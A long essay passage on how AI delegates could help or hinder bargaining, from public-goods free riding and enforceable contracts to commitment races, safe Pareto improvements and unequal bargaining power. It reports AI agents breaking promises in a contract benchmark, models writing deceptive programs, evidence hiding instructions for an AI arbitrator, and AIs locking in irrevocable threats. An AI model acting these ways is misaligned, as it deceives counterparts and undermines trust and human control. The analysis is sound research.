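| Low quality | 20 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Family B buys the low-quality cable. Family A gains 10 instead of 8, B gains 5 instead of 8, and together they are 1 worse off. B could threaten to buy nothing unless A contributes, but once A has left, B would lose its gain of 5 by carrying out the threat. Each family would like to be the one that leaves, and if both do, neither gets electricity.

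Ellingsen and Paltseva show that more rounds of talks don't solve this if people can leave for good. In their model, when three or more people want to share something like the cable, the club never includes all of them, because those who intend to free-ride leave in the first round. Each new member is also more expensive for the organiser to recruit, because every member who joins improves the shared good, so the next person gains more by staying out and buying access later. A delegate that tried to recruit 10,000 residents one at a time could face the same difficulty.

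The loss can be small, as it was with the cable, and a better contract might avoid it. If family A walked away but made a binding promise to pay 1.5 towards a high-quality cable, B would gain 5.5 by buying one and A would gain 10.5. Delegates could easily write such a promise. The outcome would be efficient, but A would still gain much more than B because it walked away, so each family would still want to leave first.

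*Confining the Coase Theorem*, a later paper by Paltseva and Ellingsen, studies a model in which two parties always reach an efficient outcome. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, some situations have no efficient equilibrium among those the paper considers. The paper suggests that joint ownership could help, because free riding depends on each party being entitled to act alone. If the ten firms needed one another's permission to automate, a firm would gain nothing by staying out of the talks.

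### Which side would AI delegates help?

Whether the nine firms cancel or give in depends on who can commit first. AI delegates could help the nine commit. Each firm could put a deposit into a program that gives the money to charity if the firm ever signs a smaller agreement. The smaller agreement would bring each of them about 0.039 more than no agreement, so a deposit above that would make the threat to cancel believable. The money has to go to somebody outside the group, because the nine would otherwise forgive one another. They must also be unable to change the program, even if all nine want to.

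The tenth firm could use the same technology. Its delegate could put down a deposit that it loses if it signs anything in the next five years. If it does this first, it is in the nine's interest to go ahead without it. If both sides commit before they learn what the other has done, all ten firms are stuck at 0.012. Ellingsen and Paltseva also point out that if a club can commit itself, outsiders can do the same, and that such contests tend to end badly. Faster delegates would shorten the time between rounds, which helps the group, but they would also make it easier for a free rider to commit first.

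A delegate that always follows its user's latest instructions can't make a believable threat by itself. When the tenth firm refuses, the owners of the other nine will want the smaller deal, and their delegates will sign it. To make the threat believable, the owners have to give up the power to change their delegates' instructions. Giving up some control over their own AIs in this way would give them more control over the joint outcome.

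People sometimes make such threats believable without any technology, because they resent free riders. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006) and later laboratory studies found that people who cared about equality were unwilling to commit themselves while others free-rode, so the agreements that formed tended to include everyone. A delegate told to earn as much as possible would accept 0.051 without resentment. Its owner could tell it to refuse, but would then have to stand by that instruction when refusing cost money.

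Experiments also support the rule that everybody must sign. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) found that without this rule, only a few players joined coalitions that required members to take full account of the effects on one another. Gerber and co-authors compared three rules for a binding agreement: everyone must join, only some must join, or the group first tries for everyone and settles for some if that fails. Requiring everyone worked best, and the weaker rules did not lead to more agreements. The third rule resembles a contract among ten firms that nine of them can later replace.

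The rule also lets a firm hold out for a better price, because its signature is essential. Ten firms that know one another's profits may be able to manage this problem. Among 10,000 residents, somebody is likely to refuse because they are angry, have misunderstood the offer or would actually lose from the deal. Even if each resident independently had a 99.9% chance of signing, the chance that all would sign would be about one in 22,000. The organisers could ask for only 9,000 signatures, but if 9,500 people were ready to sign, any one of them could withdraw without stopping the deal and leave the others to pay.

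## Making agreements binding

Okada's firms could count on a court to enforce whatever they signed. Real courts are slow and often cost more than the harm in dispute, and nobody would sue over the 60p that the truck in Krier's example owes a street. AI and cryptography could make many promises much cheaper to enforce. They would also let a party bind itself to a threat as firmly as to a promise, so better enforcement could cause conflicts as well as prevent them.

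### What a penalty has to do

The ten firms' clean-air pact needs terms precise enough for someone to judge whether a firm broke them. "Stay clean" is too vague because it doesn't settle whether a firm breaks the pact if its filter fails for an hour or if it burns a fuel the pact doesn't mention. The pact also needs someone who can observe the smoke, an arbiter to decide whether a firm broke the terms, and a penalty larger than what the polluter gained.

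A firm gained 2 by breaking the pact, so any fine above 2 was enough to deter cheating when the court caught every polluter. If inspectors catch a polluter half the time, the fine has to exceed 4. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 20, and a firm worth only 10 could not pay it.

Wrongful fines weaken deterrence. Suppose the arbiter catches half of all polluters but fines 10% of clean firms. Polluting then raises a firm's chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 5 to outweigh a gain of 2. In general, a fine *F* deters cheating if (*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*, where *p* is the chance of catching a cheat, *q* is the chance of punishing an honest party and *g* is the gain from cheating. Better monitoring raises *p* and better arbitration lowers *q*.

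### From escrow to secure hardware

Escrow makes the penalty easy to collect because nobody has to sue. Each of the ten firms could deposit 3 with a third party when it signs and get the money back at the end of the year if it stayed clean. But the firms can't use the money in the meantime, and the third party still has to find out who polluted. If inspectors catch only one polluter in ten, each firm would have to deposit more than 20 to protect a deal that gains it 7.

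A contract executed by code can release the deposit automatically if a computer can check the condition. A computer can check payments, dates and transfers of digital property. The code might also be able to collect the truck's 60p fee when the truck's location record shows it entering the street. Smoke is harder to check, because the code would rely on a sensor, and a firm could move the sensor upwind. Code also applies its terms literally, so a program that checks only the truck's location will charge it even if the police divert it into the street.

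An AI arbitrator could take the police diversion into account. In Forethought's design, parties agree in advance to send disputes to a neutral AI, which hears each side's evidence in private, investigates contested facts and pays out the escrow. People can appeal, and auditors check a sample of rulings. If a ruling cost pennies, parties could afford to enforce terms like "reasonable notice" over sums too small to justify hiring a lawyer. But the arbitrator can't recover facts that nobody recorded, and either side might hide instructions to the arbitrator in its evidence. If most arbitrators ran on the same AI model, a bias in that model would affect all their rulings.

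Sometimes a firm has the relevant records but won't show them to its rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubted that rivals could observe how much a firm automates, but a confidential AI auditor could read the firm's payroll and computing bills and report only whether it had kept automation under the agreed 35%. The auditor could also ask for records that seemed to be missing. A determined firm might still evade the audit by keeping false records or moving the automated work to a supplier the audit doesn't cover.

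With secure hardware of the kind proposed for AI mediators, rivals could get proof that the auditor is the program they agreed on, including the part that deletes what it has read. But if the firm gives the auditor a false payroll, its report will still be false.

These tools work best for payments, because a machine that already holds the money can make the agreement impossible to break. They can enforce agreements about a firm's internal choices only to the extent that those choices leave reliable records. Agreements against irreversible acts are even harder to enforce, because a penalty can't undo the act and deters only a party that expects to pay it. For example, a country that breaks an arms treaty and wins the war is unlikely to pay the fine. Rulers who control their own courts have trouble binding themselves to any agreement.

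### What AI agents do with contracts

Enforceable contracts are useful only if agents can write good ones. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested whether they can in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (July 2026), using a board game called CT-Bench. Two players try to cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one, and they must give up a chip of a square's colour to enter it. One player starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing.

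A player who lacks the colour needed for a square can ask the other player to supply it in return for a similar favour. Without a contract, the other player can agree and later refuse. The models broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Alibaba's small Qwen-3-30B.

Six models played 80 boards against copies of themselves, with instructions to be selfish. On 20 boards neither player needed the other's help, on 20 both did, and on 40 only one did. In some games, the players could first negotiate a contract listing the squares each would supply chips for. Wyse and colleagues chose the type of contract, and the players negotiated only its terms. With a coded contract, a computer moved the chips automatically, and a player who had promised a chip but couldn't supply it scored zero. With a natural-language contract, an AI judge reread the negotiation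 at every move to decide whether the agreement covered that move.

| | No contract | Coded contract | Natural-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward on all boards, as a share of the maximum | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Games in which both finished, on boards where each needed the other | 61% | 79% | 46% |

The judge's errors probably don't explain the poor result in the last column. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, although that count would miss any moves it wrongly refused. Coded and natural-language contracts each covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four between them, so they had to arrange the rest by ordinary promises. Players with natural-language contracts proposed about half as many of these promises as players with coded contracts, and when they declined to trade, they nearly always reasoned that the contract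 already covered the trade.

Coded contracts seem to help most between agents that have no reason to trust each other. On boards where each needed the other, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B and, without a contract, scored 0 to Qwen's 8. With a coded contract, they scored 54 and 47 out of a possible 70 each. But Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, and a coded contract lowered that pair's combined score from about 132 to 120.

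On the boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. All six models tested are well behind today's best, which might write more complete contracts. The game tests whether agents can use a good enforcer, but because its enforcement was free and infallible, it doesn't show whether anyone can build one.

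*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit with mostly newer models. It put six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, into four small games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. The agents proposed contracts that paid players for particular actions, voted on the proposals, and then each decided whether to accept the winner. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if nobody cooperates and 100 is the payoff if everybody does, groups averaged 7 with no help and 80 with contracts. They averaged 70 when they could hand their decisions to a mediator, 59 when the same players met repeatedly, and 23 to 32 when they changed partners but could see each new partner's past behavior.

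The last result suggests that reputation may not keep AI delegates honest. A simulation in which users switched to whichever models earned most was more encouraging. Contracts, mediators and repeated play all led to nearly full cooperation, whereas selfishness had spread in the experiment by Willis and colleagues, where agents could not make agreements. Tewolde and colleagues caution that payment contracts work only if money can replace what a party gives up, and it may not be able to replace a family's home.

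### Programs that read each other

A promise can also be binding without a fine if it depends on the other side's promise. Suppose two firms each earn 2 if both stay clean and 1 if both pollute. If only one pollutes, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. As with the ten firms, each firm earns more by polluting, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, supposed that each player submits a computer program to choose for it, and that each program can read the other. A firm could then submit a program that stays clean if the other program is identical to it and pollutes otherwise. If one firm does this, the other has these choices:

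| The other firm submits | What the first firm's program does | What the other firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Stays clean | 2 |
| A program that always pollutes | Pollutes | 1 |
| A program that always stays clean | Pollutes | 0 |

The best reply is to submit the same program, so both firms stay clean and neither can gain by switching. They don't need to meet again or build up trust. But each firm has to know that the program it reads is the one that will run, which secure hardware could prove. It also has to know that the program controls the factory, so that a manager can't get around it by opening a vent by hand.

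Requiring identical programs also makes cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs following the same rule will not cooperate if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. It describes more robust programs that can cooperate with many differently written partners, as long as both follow a certain principle of fairness.

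The language models behind today's delegates consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading them. A delegate could instead write a short program and hand the decision over to it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games this way in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Some of the models' programs were cooperative, but others were deceptive.

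Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Many of these outcomes are lopsided. Suppose firm A pollutes 40% of the time and firm B never does, so that A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. If both submit programs for this arrangement, B can't gain by backing out, because A's program would then pollute all the time and B would get at most 1. Since programs can enforce both fair and unfair deals, the firms still have to settle on one, and each would like to commit to the deal it prefers before the other does.

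### The race to commit

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and split it evenly if neither ties its own hands. Either can irrevocably bind its AI delegate to demand 70. If the other country hears of this in time, it will accept 30, because fighting would leave it with only 20. If both bind their delegates before hearing of it, they fight and end with 20 each. Each country therefore faces these results:

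| | The other waits | The other commits to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| This country commits to 70 | 70 | 20 |
| This country waits | 50 | 30 |

Committing gains a country 20 if the other waits and loses it 10 if the other also commits. If the two reason the same way and neither can see what the other is doing, the only equilibrium is for each to commit two thirds of the time. Both then commit, and so fight, in 44% of cases. Each averages about 37, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

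*The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 essay, argues that AIs which choose purely by consequences are prone to commitment races. They give in to commitments they already know about, so each one gains by committing before it learns what the other has done. The essay argues that even intelligent agents may not see the disaster coming, because the pressure to be first pushes them to commit before they have finished thinking. Threats may be fairly rare among people, but an AI might be able to rewrite itself to make a threat irrevocable, which people can't do.

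In the essay's example, two AIs both intend to be fair. Each resolves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different definitions of fairness from bargaining theory. They might later have to divide a reservoir of 100 units, of which one side can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so the side with the larger need gets 67 and the other gets 33. If the side with the larger need follows the second rule and the other follows the first, they demand 117 units between them, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

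Duvenaud imagines neighbouring polities in an arms race, each with its own very capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or each might rush to commit to its demands before the others do. The less sophisticated diplomats might also reject a complicated power-sharing deal in case it eventually left their own side powerless.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026 by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, describes such races in more detail. It divides the encounter between two AIs, Alice and Bob, into two phases. Before bargaining, each decides which commitments to make, when to make them, and how much to find out about the other's. Bargaining starts once each knows which program the other has chosen. The programs then state their demands and what they will do if talks fail. If Alice has locked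 in a demand for 50% and Bob for 70%, no split satisfies both, and each carries out its fallback, which may be to fight.

Committing first doesn't guarantee a better deal, because commitments can be conditional. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. She can also refuse to find out what Bob has committed to, which may discourage him from making an early demand, since it couldn't influence her. But if Bob does the same, both may commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

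DiGiovanni's model allows the two AIs to predict each other wrongly, which theories of equilibrium rule out, so they can fight simply because they misjudge each other. The model leaves out private information and commitments that others only half believe, and it has only two parties, so reputation plays no part. Neither DiGiovanni nor the 2019 essay estimates how often such conflicts would happen. Both describe a plausible way for capable agents to fail, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

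Delays in verifying commitments add to the danger. In DiGiovanni's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each can verify the other's commitment only after making its own. Faster verification would help, as would a waiting period in which both sides can see each other's commitments and withdraw their own. But each might then wait for the other to withdraw first.

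### Safe Pareto improvements

Another remedy is to make clashes between demands, which may still happen, less harmful. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained. For example, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) suggests that two sides about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery, giving each side the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

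Each side may well expect to win the argument and so refuse a compromise such as an even split. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require them to agree on who would have won or what is fair.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also show how programs could do this without a lottery. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting, and each insists on its own user's favourite time, which is worth 3 to that user and 1 to the other. They never agree, so both users get nothing. If each program includes a renegotiation step, they can switch to a third time, worth 1 to each user, whenever their demands clash. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, each prefers to include such a step, because it takes effect only when the outcome would otherwise be inefficient.

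That proof takes each side's beliefs about the other's demands as given, but demands might rise once clashes become less damaging. Suppose the two countries agree that if both commit to 70, each will take 30 of the territory and leave the rest empty. A country that commits then gets at least 30, which is all it would have got by giving way. Neither risks anything by committing, so both do, and each ends with 30, less than the 37 they averaged when they sometimes fought.

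In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid this problem by improving every outcome without changing the incentives. One of their methods brings in an outside investor. The two countries could bargain as before but agree never to fight. If both commit to 70, they split the territory evenly and each pays the investor 30. This leaves each with 20, the same as a war would have.

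The investor collects 60 when demands clash, which happens 44% of the time, so the right to collect is worth about 27 in advance. If the investor pays the countries that amount at the start, each gets about 13 extra whatever happens later. The payment doesn't change either country's incentive to commit, and it raises their average from 37 to 50. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such an arrangement exists for almost any game that is not a pure contest over a fixed total. But the investor has to estimate the chance of a clash and trust the countries not to take its money and then secretly agree to settle.

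Without an investor, the parties need a joint gain that they would normally leave unused. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. If they crash, each driver loses 9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Driver B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing, so B would never choose it.

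The drivers agree to announce "dare" or "swerve" instead of acting, and then to carry out the result they fixed in advance for that pair of announcements. If A announces "dare" and B announces "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 3, so they end with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both announce "dare", a random draw makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 instead of −9. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, which halves the differences between a driver's options, so whichever choice looked best before still does.

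These schemes need commitments that both sides believe, and the parties have to adopt those commitments before locking in anything incompatible. DiGiovanni warns in the agenda that AIs, or the people overseeing them, may not do so in time. If Duvenaud's diplomats wanted to replace a war with a lottery, they would also have to agree on the odds. The losing side could still go to war unless both sides had given up enough weapons before the draw.

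## Unequal bargaining power

When two countries replace a war with a lottery, a country that had a 90% chance of winning the war has a 90% chance of winning the lottery. Its neighbour avoids the destruction but will probably still lose the territory. In many ordinary deals, too, everyone who signs ends up better off than with no deal, but most of the benefit goes to the party that needed the deal least. That party may then have more power in the next one.

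### How the starting point affects the split

Economists often use a rule from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) to predict how two parties will divide a gain. Nash assumed that both parties are rational, know each other's preferences and are "equal in bargaining skill". The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal. If they are dividing 100 and would get *d*₁ and *d*₂ at the disagreement point, the first party's share is the value of *x* that maximises (*x* − *d*₁)(100 − *x* − *d*₂).

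If both would get nothing without a deal, the product is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest when each gets 50. If the first party could get 60 alone and the second still nothing, the possible deals look like this:

| First party gets | Second party gets | First party's gain over 60 | Second party's gain over 0 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
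| 90 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 300 |

The bargaining solution gives one party 80 and the other 20. Without a deal, they would get 60 and 0. The deal adds 40, which they split equally, but the first party still ends up with four times as much as the second.

Poverty can also reduce a party's share. Suppose both parties would again get nothing without a deal, but the second is so poor that its satisfaction rises with the square root of what it gets, which makes 25 worth half as much to it as the full 100. The Nash solution gives it about 33 and the other party about 67, because a breakdown would hurt the poorer party more.

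The 80–20 split also depends on how the first party gets its 60. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected in *An Outside Option Experiment* that economists often treat anything a party could get elsewhere as its disagreement point. If the first party has to leave the talks for good to collect 60, its threat to leave matters only when leaving beats the deal on offer. The two would otherwise split the 100 equally, so the second party has to raise its offer from 50 to 60, but no further. An outside option worth 40 would make no difference. In their experiment, this prediction did well compared with the conventional one.

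A factory that keeps polluting and earning during the talks is therefore in a stronger position than one that would have to move to another town. Residents could weaken the first factory's position with a court order that stopped the pollution until the two sides agreed.

### One deal after another

A party that does well in one deal may have a better disagreement point in the next. Suppose two companies run a delivery service that earns 100 a year, and they renegotiate the split every year. A legal fight would cost them 20 in total, leaving 80 to divide, and the company that earned more last year could afford better lawyers. For each point it earned above 50, it would win 1.5 more than half of the 80, and the other company would get 1.5 less. If company A earned 52 last year and company B earned 48, a fight would leave A with 43 and B with 37. They avoid the fight and split the 20 they save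 equally, so A gets 53 and B gets 47.

The next year, A bargains from 53. The table shows what happens if the companies consider only the current year, and compares this with a case where last year's income matters less and A starts with 80.

| Deals made | A's share if each point is worth 1.5 in a fight | A's share if each point is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 80 |
| 1 | 53 | 65 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 57.5 |
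| 4 | 60 | 52 |
| 6 | 73 | 50.5 |
| 8 | 90 | 50 |

In both cases, B gets 10 more each year by signing than by fighting. In the first case, B ends up with a tenth of the income, although nobody forced it to sign.

A weaker side can lose everything through bargaining even if it looks ahead. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that care about the future and divide territory under the threat of war. In his simplest case, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and one state makes all the demands. Each year, that state takes a slice just small enough that the other would rather lose it than fight. If a war would do the other state damage equal to the value of holding the entire territory for a year, and both states value next year at 90% of this year, each slice is 1% of the territory. If the other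 state started with half of the territory, it disappears after 50 years without a war.

That outcome is economically efficient because the states waste nothing on fighting. Fearon found that how much the weaker state loses depends on how much power each concession transfers. If a little more territory greatly improves the odds of winning a war, a state that starts out clearly weaker loses everything or nearly everything. If it improves them only slightly, almost any starting division leads to a rough balance. These patterns hold under many different bargaining procedures, so a better mediator would probably not prevent the weaker state's losses.

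An enforceable promise could prevent it. Company B could refuse to sign in the first year without a long-term contract that fixed the split, and a court could hold A to it. B would do best to insist on this early, while it could still do well in a fight. Fearon's states have no such court, so the stronger one can't commit itself to stop asking for more.

A small advantage at the start can therefore grow. A party may have that advantage because it has more rights and money, because it has better alternatives if talks fail, or because its agent negotiates better. The remedies differ in which of these sources of advantage they change.

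### Rights and money

Krier's poor farmer, who sells pollution rights cheaply to get cash, shows why it matters who holds a right at the start. Suppose a factory gains £2,000 by polluting. Three farmers would dislike the smoke equally, but they differ in wealth:

| Farmer | Least the farmer would accept | Most the farmer could pay | Result if the farmer has a right to clean air | Result if the factory has a right to pollute |
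|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | £3,000 | £3,000 | Clean air | Clean air, and the farmer pays |
| Has £500 | £3,000 | £500 | Clean air | Smoke |
| Will lose the farm without £1,000 tomorrow | £1,000 | £0 | Smoke, and the factory pays | Smoke |

When the farmer has £500, neither side can afford to buy the right from the other, so there is smoke only if the law gives the right to the factory. The farmer in debt gets smoke in either case, but is paid between £1,000 and £2,000 for it only if the law starts from a right to clean air. All six results are efficient, because no further deal between farmer and factory would help both.

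If lawmakers banned the sale of such rights, the farmer in debt would keep the clean air but lose the farm, so the ban would harm the person it was supposed to protect. A loan of £1,000 would help more. A better delegate might get £1,900 from the factory instead of £1,100, but the farmer would still need to sell.

The same difficulty affects one of Krier's examples of accountability. A billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party would have to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. Suppose two beaches, one in a rich town and one in a poor town, each have 2,000 regular visitors. Those in the rich town want £200 each to stay away for a day, and those in the poor town want £20. Closing the first beach would cost £400,000 and the second £40,000, so a billionaire willing to pay up to £100,000 will always choose the poor town. Its visitors gain from every sale, but only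 they repeatedly lose access to their beach.

Krier attributed part of the contrast between a Brazilian favela and the Hamptons to the difficulty of organising. But even if favela residents could organise instantly, they could still accept a much lower price than Hamptons residents would, because they need the money more. Delegates that faithfully represent poor people will convey that need as part of those people's preferences.

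### Somewhere else to go

Coalitions help most when they improve what their members would get without a deal. In the example of the ten polluting firms, a firm with perfect air filters would earn 3 without a deal, while the other nine would each end at −7. If all ten stay clean, their results add up to 0 instead of −60. The Nash solution divides that gain of 60 equally, so the other nine each pay 1 to the firm with filters, which ends with 9 even though it doesn't need the clean air.

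The other nine can do better by first signing a pact among themselves. If they all stay clean while the firm with filters pollutes, each of them ends at −1 instead of −7. That firm's cooperation then adds only 6 to the total. If the ten split that gain equally, each of the nine pays the firm with filters 0.4, for a total of 3.6. The pact cuts the price of its cooperation by more than half because the nine now have less to lose if it refuses.

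A coalition can't raise its price above the cost of the other side's next-best alternative. Suppose a driver brings a haulage company £60,000 a year and an AI system could do the same work for £20,000. Drivers who bargain separately might get less than £20,000. A union that includes every driver could raise each driver's pay to £20,000, but if it demanded more, the company would buy the AI instead. If the AI's price falls to £10,000, so does the most that the union can win, which means the union loses bargaining power when its members need it most.

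Delegates can also improve their users' outside options by searching for other jobs, buyers or suppliers. That helps someone who has overlooked a better offer, but not someone who has no better offer to find. Savings or a guaranteed income would help both, since people with money to live on can afford to refuse a bad deal.

### Better and worse delegates

Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill often fails when one side has a better AI. The stronger model got better prices in Project Deal, and Liang and Xu found a similar gap when they paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 captured 52% of the gain when buying from GPT-5-mini, which captured only 35% when buying from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did well as a seller partly by holding out for longer.

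Patience mattered more than the choice of model. In those pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 67% when the seller lost far more from delay to about 26% when the buyer did. A person with urgent bills can't wait as long as a company with cash in the bank, so differences in wealth can affect the split even when both sides have the same AI.

A delegate could pretend to be patient. Liang and Xu point out that users can choose how patiently their agents act, however much delay hurts the users themselves. But in their bargaining setup, both sides knew how patient each agent was set to be. A factory that suspected a farmer's delegate of bluffing could wait a month, and the farmer would have to endure the delay.

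One finding is more encouraging. When sellers were much more patient than buyers, the theory predicted that buyers would get about 13% of the gain, but they got 40%. When buyers were much more patient, they got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. In both cases the models split the gain more evenly than predicted, which protected the weaker side. But a company that trains its own negotiator for profit has a strong incentive to remove that tendency.

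In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish inequalities in whether people have an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run. They compare running many agents to directing a workforce. An insurer could assign a hundred agents to search for reasons to refuse a claim, while the claimant has only one to answer them. More agents don't always help, since near-identical ones tend to duplicate each other's work. Sharp and colleagues note that much of this inequality remains unmeasured, and suggest comparing free and premium agents in controlled negotiations.

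Krier expects cheap technology to solve much of the problem, and observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison works for the basic product, but a billionaire gains little from owning a thousand phones, whereas a company could gain an advantage by running a thousand agents on one dispute or paying for a model that isn't on general sale. Competition may therefore give everyone a good agent and still leave wealthy parties with more or better ones.

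Krier suggests that governments or charities provide basic agents to people who can't afford a good delegate, much as they provide public defenders, or give them vouchers like those Sweden uses for schools. He would fund agents generously for voting, healthcare and education, but not for disputes over garage parking. An alternative is to give everyone an allowance of computing power to use as they like. Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea called "universal basic agency", which treats access to a good enough agent as something justice requires, like the basic goods in John Rawls's philosophy.

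These schemes would most help people whose agents now make costly mistakes. The weakest models Liang and Xu tested often signed contracts that lost money, and the best never did, so a decent minimum standard could prevent much of the worst harm. It wouldn't close the gap between agents that only meet the standard and better ones. A single public provider could also leave citizens dependent on one company, and citizens in a dispute with the government might not trust an agent it had chosen.

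*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses another remedy, in which agents carry credentials and deal only with others of similar ability. That could work in a large market, where a buyer can ignore a seller whose agent is too strong. But residents can't choose which factory opens next to them, and the factory can still pollute if they refuse to negotiate with its agent. According to the paper, the problem probably has no easy solution, but agents could also do a lot to weaken online platforms' power over their users. The paper leaves open whether unequal agents are worse than existing inequalities.

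### Companies and states have delegates too

Even if every citizen had an excellent delegate, companies and governments would have them too. This is the main argument of *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a June 2025 post by Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit thinks personal delegates would help but would not be enough to keep people in control.

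Suppose, as an illustration, that people now hold 60% of the power to act in the world, while companies and states hold 20% each. If only people received AI delegates, their share would grow. Kulveit finds it strange to expect that only people would have them, since the AI laboratories and the US government would hardly go without them. Once everyone has delegates, those who spend more on computing will have more capable ones.

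Large companies can already hire better lawyers than their customers can. Kulveit replies that those lawyers are still human. The company often reasons no better than its best employee on the case, and a clever opponent can beat that employee. A cheap personal AI would have no such chance against the most expensive corporate one. Organisations may also gain more from AI than individuals do, because they now lose time and information whenever work passes between employees.

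There is little evidence for the point about computing power. Liang and Xu found that giving GPT-5.2 a larger reasoning budget made negotiations faster but didn't change the split. However, their agents bargained over one contract with known payoffs, so they had little to discover by reasoning longer. They would have much more to discover in a long lawsuit or a campaign to change planning law. Kulveit's own group had to cut its experiments on bargaining between AIs almost to nothing because it lacked funding.

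Kulveit's point about coordination seems stronger, because it holds even if all the delegates are equally capable. A company can give its 1,000 delegates one goal and let them share everything they know, while the delegates of 1,000 residents serve people with different goals. Each resident has a reason to exaggerate the harm or leave others to pay, so faithful delegates will work against one another in ways that the company's delegates have no reason to.

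One reader replied that delegates whose users share values could coordinate far better than human organisers, so companies would lose part of their advantage. This is plausible for a tenants' association whose members all want the same repair, but less so for 10,000 people who must divide a payment.

Another reader proposed that the government give each citizen an equally powerful AI, and that these AIs debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. Their users would still differ in wealth, and a third participant noted that rich people could follow strategies that require capital and use the profits to pull further ahead. Kulveit proposes a political remedy, a state that works to keep its citizens powerful.

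### The monkeys' forest

Duvenaud tells a story about monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some monkeys have loyal human representatives who argue for them honestly, but other people and organisations in the city care only about their own growth. The representatives see what is happening, but looking after monkeys leaves them less able to create wealth than their rivals, and they become a small group with little influence. Governments and companies keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell, and the rent then ruins them.

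For example, suppose the forest and the monkeys' investments are each worth 100 at the start. The investments grow by 5% a year, the city's demand raises the value of the land by 20% a year, and the monkeys pay an annual tax of 1% of that value. For the first ten years, their investments grow despite the tax. In the twentieth year, they can't pay it. They sell the forest for about 3,800, which seems like a large sum, and rent it back for 4% of its value each year. Because the land's value keeps rising, the money runs out after another eleven years.

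Even if the representatives had negotiated every one of these deals perfectly, the monkeys would still have been ruined, because their wealth grows more slowly than the price of what they need. If their investments had also grown by 20% a year, they could have paid the tax for about a century. The story therefore depends on most of the new wealth going to things the monkeys don't own. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud compared this to the English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created.

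People may be better placed than the monkeys, since many own shares or pensions that would rise in value with an AI boom. Those who live on wages and own little are closer to the monkeys. Early, widespread ownership of the companies that benefit would help them, as would a law exempting homes from the tax. In the story, though, the city makes the laws, and the monkeys can't vote there.

### One person, one vote

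Of the remedies, Krier's proposal for equal votes on community matters most directly limits the influence of money. If the poor town's visitors vote on whether their beach is for sale, the billionaire's £100,000 has no effect unless a majority wants to sell. The vote can also decide what rights people have before they start bargaining. For example, a town could vote to give residents a right to clean air, which would have protected the farmer with £500 in savings.

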